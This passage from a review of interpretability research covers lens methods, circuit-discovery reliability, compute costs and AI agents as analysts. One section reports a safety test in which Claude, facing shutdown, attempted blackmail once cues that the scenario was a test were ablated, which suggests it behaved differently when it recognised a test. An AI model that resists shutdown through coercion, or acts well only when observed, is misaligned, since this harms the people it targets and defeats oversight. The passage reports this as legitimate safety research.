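Rotating all the directions together leaves K unchanged, so it can compare models with different internal coordinates. Two fits of the same model score about 0.997. Different models at matching depths score about 0.5–0.7, so their J-spaces have much in common but are far from interchangeable. Within one model, K also separates the layers into an early block, a long middle block and a late block, as in Claude, and the boundaries recurred in all six experiments. Nanda also saw blocks in Qwen3.6-27B, but they were less distinct and numbered four or five.

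The second measure estimates capacity. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variance along independent directions, the effective number of directions is

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

Two directions with equal variance count as 2 effective directions, while variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6. For the 4,096 tokens, middle layers had between 200 and 600 effective directions. This number is closer to the size of a vocabulary than to the number of words in use, so it is a different quantity from the capacity that Gurnee and colleagues measured in Claude, where about 25 J-lens directions were active at once.

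Bakouch also warns that the lens depends on the text used to fit it, because J is an average over that text. Gurnee and colleagues had tried several changes to their text and found no meaningful improvement, but the resulting lenses may still have differed. Anyone comparing two published lenses should check that both were fitted to the same kind of text.

### Better lenses and the early layers

In Claude, the J-lens showed almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether there was nothing to find or whether the lens failed there. *R-lens* (2026) provides good evidence that the result was at least partly due to a failure of the lens. The R-lens averages derivatives in the same way but computes them with the rules of relevance patching, which hold normalisation factors constant and avoid counting credit twice in gated MLPs. Its developers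 expected this to help most in early layers, where errors have built up over the most layers.

In one open model, the R-lens showed "basketball" at the word "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. The developers also ablated each lens's direction for the hidden step on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens direction.

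"Verbalizable" content can appear earlier than the J-lens suggested. A word can be readable before many later parts of the model use it, so this doesn't show that the workspace starts earlier. In a separate experiment without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude blends of two country names. Its activations followed the blend in early layers, then switched sharply to one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the model. Nobody has offered an alternative explanation for that boundary. The number of blocks is less certain, since the R-lens showed two or three in the same Qwen model where the J-lens had shown four or five.

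Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, went further with the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a matrix J_c to each cluster c, and combine them with learned weights:

J = Σ w_c · J_c.

The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Because it is still one matrix per layer, it can replace the J-lens.

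For each prompt, fitting a lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, though software can batch the passes. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts worked nearly as well as 1,000. Many people have therefore published lenses for others to download. *jspace-lenses* covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lenses and R-lenses, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers a mixture-of-experts model with about 950 billion parameters. Shone and Dunlap used a J-lens to read the outputs of Llama's neurons.

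All these lenses return a ranked list of single tokens, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe another approach from Anthropic, the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a passage of text and then tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. This pushes the text to include the information needed for the reconstruction. The text can express phrases and relationships, but Gurnee and colleagues note that the method takes much more compute than a J-lens and may add details that are not in the activation.

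### What only Anthropic can check

Outsiders can test whether language models in general have a J-space, but a negative result on an open model does not refute the claim about Claude. The search for planned rhymes in Qwen may have failed because of the model or because of the experiment. Only Anthropic can run the same code on Claude, which would help to determine the cause.

The same is true of Anthropic's uses of the lens in safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "fake" before Claude had written anything. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers ablated words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it did so in 13. They conclude that Claude had refrained partly because it recognised the test. Nanda is less sure, because the ablation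 may simply stop Claude from writing that the scenario is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. Separating these explanations would take further experiments on Claude.

In the closest open test, a reader of Nanda's review used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

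## How well the explanations hold up under testing

Other researchers have since repeated, narrowed or corrected most of the explanations in the last eight sections. The table gives one main result from each.

| Case | Model | Unit of analysis | Intervention | How much it explained | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | Small attention-only models | Attention heads | Ablating induction heads | Almost all of the token-loss difference | Copying confirmed in larger models; other heads matter more for few-shot tasks |
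| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads | Replacing all other heads' outputs with averages | 87% of the logit difference | Similar circuits in GPT-2 medium and Pythia; signals differ with the order of the names |
| Addition | GPT-J | Directions for numbers | Patching in a fitted helix | 86% of the effect of patching in the real vector | Partly reconciled with the heuristics account in Llama; carrying still unexplained |
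| Dallas and Austin | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Swapping Texas for California | No share measured; the answer became "Sacramento" | Repeated in Gemma-2 2B; same steps found among Llama's neurons |
| Single neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLP neurons | Replacing a neuron's activity with predictions from its description | 73% of the recoverable damage, one neuron at a time | Independent support in Llama 3.1 8B |
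| Sinks and high-norm patches | LLaMA2-7B | Entries of the residual stream | Zeroing four values | Accuracy fell from 69% to 37% | Similar effects in many models; purpose disputed |
| Image recognition | OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 | Attention heads | Keeping only what 60 descriptions per head could express | Accuracy of 72.8%, against 75.3% for the full model | Text-reading heads confirmed by two groups; place heads helped little in the largest model |
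| Unspoken words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens directions | Swapping the hidden step | The predicted answer on 70% of 50 questions | Partly replicated in Qwen3.6-27B |

The figures in the fifth column can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 87% for indirect objects is the score of a whole circuit, while the 86% for addition covers only the vector representing a single number.

All eight explanations are supported by interventions, but some interventions test more specific predictions than others. An ablation tests whether the model gets worse, which could happen for many reasons. The swaps in the Dallas and J-lens experiments test whether the model gives one particular wrong answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident. However, a successful swap confirms only one step and doesn't show how much else in the model takes part.

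Most of the general criticisms concern circuits, and many use the "Mary and John" task because its circuit is so well documented.

### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand. Software can now search for circuits among the connections between heads and MLPs, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,500. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe the main methods:

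- *ACDC* works backwards from the output. It ablates one connection at a time and discards those that hardly change the result.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients.
- *Edge pruning* gives each connection an adjustable switch, and trains the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few connections as possible.

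These methods make it easy to find a circuit in a new model, and to run the search twice and compare the results. Researchers discovered several of the problems below by making such comparisons.

### Scores that change with the ablation

A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that go into such a score, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token. They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

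A later study kept the "Mary and John" circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with averages at particular tokens. Ablating connections instead of heads at those tokens, which better matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, pushed the median score well above 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

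The scores also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. The scores also varied a lot between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

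Some of this variation comes from how researchers ablate parts of a model. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny, hand-built transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems to belong in the circuit if researchers zero it, because that destroys information the model uses, but not if they replace its value with one from another input, because that changes nothing. Three automated methods had appeared to miss part of this model's circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same type of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct answer.

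The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. In GPT-2, when activations outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, the circuit must also determine that the output should be a name, whereas replacing them with averages takes this as given. Researchers can address this by stating which version of the task they are testing, but that doesn't help when a score changes with the order of averaging.

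Circuits made of features can also have faithfulness scores far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in Gemma, both on temporarily ambiguous sentences. The scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as the circuits grew.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

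Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and gives the right name a logit difference of 4 if at least two of them are working:

| Heads working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 |
| Any two | 4 |
| Any one | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The circuit {A, B} has a faithfulness of (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1. Ablating it leaves only C, which scores 0, so its completeness score is also ideal. Neither head can be dropped from the circuit. The same is true of {B, C} and {A, C}, and no head belongs to all three circuits. An analyst who found {A, B} would have good scores but the wrong explanation, because any two of the three heads are enough. Ablating one head at a time in the full model would be even more misleading, because the score would not change. Testing every pair would show that any two heads work.

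Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively checked very small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and showed that many different explanations can fit the same network. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

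Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to do far more with its parts, so these counts may not apply to it. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network, but its task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, is still very simple.

Chen and colleagues also found that very different circuits can perform the same task in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the "Mary and John" task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. They used zero ablation, so each circuit had to work with everything else switched off. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. Each circuit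 alone scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, and ablating either reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 searches for this task. Other tasks gave similar results.

These circuits may be less independent than the 4.1% suggests. Ablating the first circuit leaves all of the second except the 96 shared connections, yet the ablated model does no better than guessing. Either the second circuit needs some of those 96, or the other remaining connections interfere with it.

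Three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP, from the MLP to head 10.7, and from the head to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the negative heads, which normally lower the right answer's score. A likely reason is that the head's queries and keys receive no input in this tiny circuit, so it attends equally to every token. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit's success depends on the rest of the model being off.

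Chen and colleagues report that removing any one of the three connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This resembles the example with three heads. When they excluded all three connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task but found good ones for each order of the names separately.

The number of circuits that pass also depends on how strict the test is. When edge pruning had to find circuits that preserved the model's whole distribution of predictions, rather than just its choice between two names, the lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340. The circuits still differed substantially, but the increase suggests that stricter tests would rule out many of the alternatives.

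Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets someone control it. Finding a second circuit for a task doesn't refute the claim that the heads in the first are sufficient for the task, but it does refute the claim that they are the heads that the model uses.

### Consistency and specificity

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled the prompts for three tasks 100 times and repeated the search in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the prompts or settings gave very different circuits. Approximate methods explain only part of this variation, since the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small also varied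 a lot from prompt to prompt. The researchers recommend routinely resampling during circuit discovery and reporting how much the circuits vary.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured whether the same model parts recur across prompts for a task (*consistency*) and whether they matter more for that task than for others (*specificity*). They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, "Mary and John" sentences and school science questions. Using 1,000 prompts per task, they defined a task's circuit as the parts whose EAP-IG scores were in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

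| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that was also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit, compared with another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. Relevance patching showed the same pattern. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

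Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is roughly 23,000 to 35,000, so the 3.9% that recurred amounts to about 900 to 1,400 neurons. The low percentage is less discouraging than it sounds, because Arora and colleagues needed only 200 or so neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama. The neurons that did not recur may be specific to particular prompts, or may have been included only because the researchers took a fixed 10%.

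The low specificity of heads and MLPs is a more serious problem because it affects how to interpret shared circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLPs, which probably do general work that most tasks need. The other three were heads, one of which was an attention sink. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks in GPT-2 medium might reflect only this kind of general work. Their success in correcting the model's answers about colours is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

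The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found by EAP-IG for two different tasks.

### How to compare two circuits

Claims that two models share a circuit also depend on the method of comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026) tested this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using simple logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and varied only details such as the names, so differences between circuits were unlikely to come from differences in the task. Their models had about 416 million parameters. Some were ordinary, and others had most of their weights fixed at zero.

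Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model with those in a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was 0.666, about what two lists of ten would have if they shared eight heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties by choosing the heads that came first in its numbering, which put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, and a random baseline gave 0.155.

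Some other claims held up. Sheng and Fu removed the parts that a model used for a combined proof but not for its individual steps. In the model with 75% zeros, this reduced accuracy on five kinds of combined proof from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the individual steps stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the removed parts are specific to combined proofs, and it doesn't depend on matching heads between models.

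### Benchmarks and statistical tests

One response to inconsistent tests is for everyone to use the same one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that fixes the prompts, the contrasting prompts and the type of ablation. It covers four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. To avoid depending on one cut-off, it measures faithfulness, f, in circuits that keep different fractions, k, of the connections, from 0.1% up to all of them. It then calculates two scores:

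CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far its behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and EAP-IG had 0.03. On hard science questions in Llama, the best methods did no better than 0.18. Patching each connection exactly, instead of estimating its effect, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. The Qwen score may be worse because the researchers used fewer prompts for this slow method, or because testing one connection at a time misses how connections act in combination.

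*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which three teams entered the circuit part. One team combined scores from four methods and raised CPR on GPT-2's "Mary and John" task to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. Another repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others, which gave very good CMD scores on most tasks. Both results suggest that researchers can average out some of the instability. But a CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuit favours the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, so it may help someone who wants better performance but is a poor explanation of the model.

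The benchmark also tests claims about what a part of a model represents. For example, if a part represents the carry in 17 + 25, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama, a method trained to find such a part succeeded on 65% of tests at its best layer, so researchers have only partly located the carry, even for two-digit sums.

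A shared benchmark lets researchers compare methods, but it can't show that its ablation is the right one. Chen and colleagues also object that rewarding the smallest faithful circuit assumes there is one best circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests for a single circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
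- *Independence*: with the circuit removed, what is left should have scores unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random one that the researchers had added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand passed all three tests: equivalence, independence and minimality. Of four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for "Mary and John" sentences and for comparing years passed none. All four were still far better than random circuits, so failing a strict test doesn't make a circuit worthless. Passing the equivalence or independence test doesn't prove a circuit correct, because a circuit passes these tests unless the data provide evidence against it.

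### Grouping prompts and matching explanations

Averaging over prompts can hide differences like those Rai and colleagues found between variants of the "Mary and John" task. They also tested variants of three other tasks, and only 43 of the 136 pairs of circuits worked in both directions. All nine pairs for continuing repeated sequences did, which fits other evidence that this mechanism is unusually robust.

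One approach is to compute attribution scores for each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks completely. In seven pairs of task variants, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. For these pairs, the method put most examples of each variant in separate groups, and for four of them the resulting circuits clearly explained different variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The groups are therefore useful as hypotheses, and they are most reliable when the mechanisms differ a lot.

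Two circuits with different parts may also carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test this without knowing the explanations, they make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the variant is always more similar and 1 if each is more similar half the time, in which case the test doesn't distinguish the variant from the other model.

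The first test used 600 small transformers that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The method distinguished the algorithms. The four that began by sorting the list had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that relied on counting. On the "Mary and John" task, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier evidence that the two families solve the task somewhat differently. However, models within a family also share training data and design, which could make their vectors similar for other reasons. The method also needs a circuit to start from, so any mistakes in that circuit carry over into its results.

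### Checks for any circuit claim

- **Prompts:** Does the circuit still work on reworded prompts that the researchers did not use to find it?
- **Ablation:** What did they put in place of the ablated parts, and does the score survive a different choice?
- **Spread:** Does the circuit match the model on most individual prompts, or only on average?
- **Redundancy:** Did they ablate the circuit itself, and try removing parts in combination?
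- **Repeatability:** How similar is the circuit when they resample the prompts or use another method, and how much overlap would chance or tied scores produce?
- **Specificity:** Does ablating it harm this task more than ablating another task's circuit would?
- **Prediction:** Does the explanation correctly predict a particular new answer, such as "Sacramento", as well as a loss of accuracy?

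## What outside analysts can do, and what they cannot reach

Most of the experiments described so far need only a trained model and a way to change its activations. An analyst runs the model on some prompts, sometimes runs a backward pass to get gradients, and stores the activations of interest. Training uses the same operations, but on trillions of tokens.

A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token in a forward pass. Gradients for the activations take about 2N more. Training takes about 6N in total, because it also needs gradients for the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to

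6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose an analyst patches each of its 1,056 attention heads and MLPs, one at a time, on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens. That takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 20 × 1,000 × 1,056 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about one two-millionth of the training. Attribution estimates all 1,056 effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, so it costs about 350 times less again.

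### Memory and cost for three sizes of model

Memory is usually the tighter limit. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes. Training with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages.

Analysts can rent graphics cards by the hour. On 3 December 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental* price index listed an RTX 3090 from $0.17 an hour and an RTX A6000 from $0.33. The much faster H100 was priced at $2.73 on one marketplace in October, according to Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports nearly the same price for completed rentals, but a median advertised price of $3.53.

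The table's figures are based on the lowest of these prices, the same 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens, typical numbers of heads and MLPs for each model size, and cards running at a third of their rated speed.

| | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 4 GB | 16 GB | 60 GB |
| Memory to train the model, before activations | 32 GB | 128 GB | 480 GB |
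| Card with room for analysis | RTX 3090 (24 GB) | RTX A6000 (48 GB) | H100 (80 GB) |
| Heads and MLPs to patch | 230 | 1,060 | 4,200 |
| Time to patch them all | 13 minutes | 1.8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Cost | $0.04 | $0.60 | $12 |

Real studies cost more because short prompts use a GPU inefficiently and most runs are false starts. But even 100 runs of the 8-billion-parameter experiment would cost about $60. The 30-billion-parameter model would need a second H100 to compute gradients on long prompts.

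Storing activations can take more resources than computing them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so saving all their activations takes 0.9 MB per token. The 1,000 short prompts would fill 18 GB, and ten million tokens would fill 9 TB. Analysts therefore tend to save one layer at a time or recompute what they need.

Most individuals can't afford to run the largest open models. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 2.2 TB at 16 bits. Holding them in memory would require 28 H100s, which together rent for about $76 an hour. Lower precision reduces the memory needed but changes the activations slightly.

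### Which models are open, and how open

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the families with open weights, and Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin among those that also come with training data and code. Some developers fall in between. NVIDIA, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Licences for open-weight models also vary, but many of the extra conditions concern large commercial services and matter little to an analyst.

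Full releases are rare among the best-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

Pythia has been the standard choice for studying training, but it dates from 2023. In November 2026 Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes OLMo, released a possible successor called Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five share the same basic design and training recipe. Ai2 also published checkpoints, code and training logs, so researchers can restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed. The models are hybrids, which usually means that recurrent layers replace some of the attention layers, so findings about their attention heads may not apply directly to ordinary transformers.

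### Shared software and dictionaries

The TransformerLens library gives internal parts the same names across more than 200 model architectures, so an analyst can save or replace a head's output in a few lines of code. The nnsight library can send an experiment to a remote computer that already holds the model, which lets many people share one copy. NDIF, a free service for researchers, runs such experiments on models including several sizes of Llama 3.1. The circuit-tracer library builds attribution graphs and was used to reproduce the Dallas result in Gemma.

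CircuitKIT combines 13 methods of finding circuits with tests of the results. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue that the practical obstacle to studying new tasks has been preparing pairs of contrasting prompts. The two prompts in each pair must differ in the right respect and have the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT can generate the second prompt, for instance by replacing a name with another of the same type, and it checks a dataset for problems before the search begins.

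Default settings can also mislead. When a user asks CircuitKIT for individual MLP neurons, by default it scores the entries of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues' circuits in Llama were about 100 times larger when built from those entries, so a newcomer who accepts the default could conclude that a behaviour involves far more neurons than it does.

Published dictionaries save outsiders the largest expense. To make Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google had trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the same work would take about 55,000 H100 hours, or $150,000 at the October price, an average of a few hundred dollars per autoencoder. An outsider can afford to train a dictionary for one layer, but rarely for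 a whole model.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders and some dictionaries that span several layers, which circuit tracing requires. Llama Scope provides sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained natural language autoencoders for several open models.

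Neuronpedia hosts many of these dictionaries online. Visitors can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it, and change its strength to see how the model's output changes, without renting a GPU. They can also check published claims more easily by trying different prompts on the same feature.

### AI agents as research labour

If computing is this cheap, a study mainly takes people's time, and AI agents can now do much of the work. In Goodfire's study of neurons in a Qwen model, for example, agents ran the experiments and wrote the descriptions.

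In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads and MLPs from six published circuits and asked it to explain each component. The agent looked at attention patterns, patched activations and wrote new prompts to test its ideas. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, so a circuit with 26 heads would take about 370. Its explanations often matched those of the original researchers.

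The comparison with published work doesn't show that the agent's experiments helped, because a model that has read the papers can repeat their conclusions. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude had memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, also did about as well as the agent.

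Circuits that nobody has written about are a fairer test of language model agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow the steps of known programs, so the correct role of each part was known. Their agents sorted up to 79% of the parts into the correct one of five categories, such as "combines two values". Their written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, but often their tests were incomplete or their code didn't run. The best agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a Llama 3 8B circuit that adds three numbers.

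Finding a useful feature seems harder than recognising when it is active. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and asked them to find the best feature for each among 131,072 in a Gemma 2 model. The best agent's features separated texts about the concept from other texts almost as well as an expert's choices (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). But when Tan and colleagues used the features to steer the model's writing, no agent scored above 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the expert's choices. Agents designed good comparisons but often misread the measurements. Scores rose with the general ability of the models behind the agents, so the newest models may do better.

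It is less clear whether agents benefit from looking inside a model at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current mechanistic tools, including one that answers questions about activations, gave agents no clear advantage. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders beat agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The results may differ because the studies used different tools or different tests.

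When experiments are easier to run, they also produce more false findings. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses about a model, of which 50 are true. If its tests detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly accept 5% of the false ones, it will report 40 real findings and about 48 false ones. A researcher who can test only 20 carefully chosen hypotheses has less of this problem. So as agents make experiments easier to run, a larger share of the effort has to go into checking findings on held-out prompts, repeating runs and reading the code.

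Some checks can also be automated. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable. If an agent is right that two heads both copy names, swapping them should do little harm. A successful swap doesn't show that the description is right, since the heads could share some other job, but the test can expose a wrong grouping without an expert's help.

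### What stays out of reach

None of the analysis above works through an interface that returns only text, so outside analysts cannot patch activations in Claude, GPT or Gemini. The best available substitute is to study an open model with similar abilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count runs from the day Claude Fable 5.1 first reached its score. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. All these figures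 exclude models that companies have not released.

For circuit analysis, the practical lag is much longer. Many of the most detailed studies use Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, because it fits on one GPU and already has dictionaries and neuron descriptions. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, but Google DeepMind (2025) didn't announce dictionaries for it until December. An analyst can start on a new model the day its weights appear, but would have to work without most of these shared resources. Even if an open model matches a closed one's benchmark score, it may reach its answers differently.

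Outside analysts can learn less about an open model when its training data has not been released. With the data, they can look for what in training caused a behaviour, as well as the mechanism that produces it. Ai2 describes how Goodfire used data from the last stages of OLMo's training to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, then tested targeted fixes. An analyst might find the neurons behind the same behaviour in Qwen or Llama, but could not trace it to specific examples because the training data for those models is not public.

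Outsiders also don't see what people ask deployed models, or the hidden instructions and filters that companies add, so they have to test explanations on public text and their own prompts. This matters most for rare behaviour. Something that happens once in a million conversations would probably never appear in an outsider's sample, but a company that handles a billion conversations would have about a thousand examples.

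### When a result carries over to larger models

Results that follow from a transformer's design are the most likely to carry over. For example, softmax encourages attention sinks, which appear in Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models still rely on induction heads to continue repeated sequences, a task that a single layer of practical size can't do.

Algorithms carry over between models better than the components that implement them. Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters complete the "Mary and John" sentences in similar stages, but with different attention heads. Even the stages are less certain to recur in another model family, where the design and training data differ.

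A mechanism may also matter less in a larger model, as induction heads do for few-shot tasks. An analyst who tested only the 70-million-parameter model would have thought induction heads were as important as function vector heads. This is a good reason to use model families such as Pythia, Gemma 3 and Olmicro, which offer several sizes of similar design.

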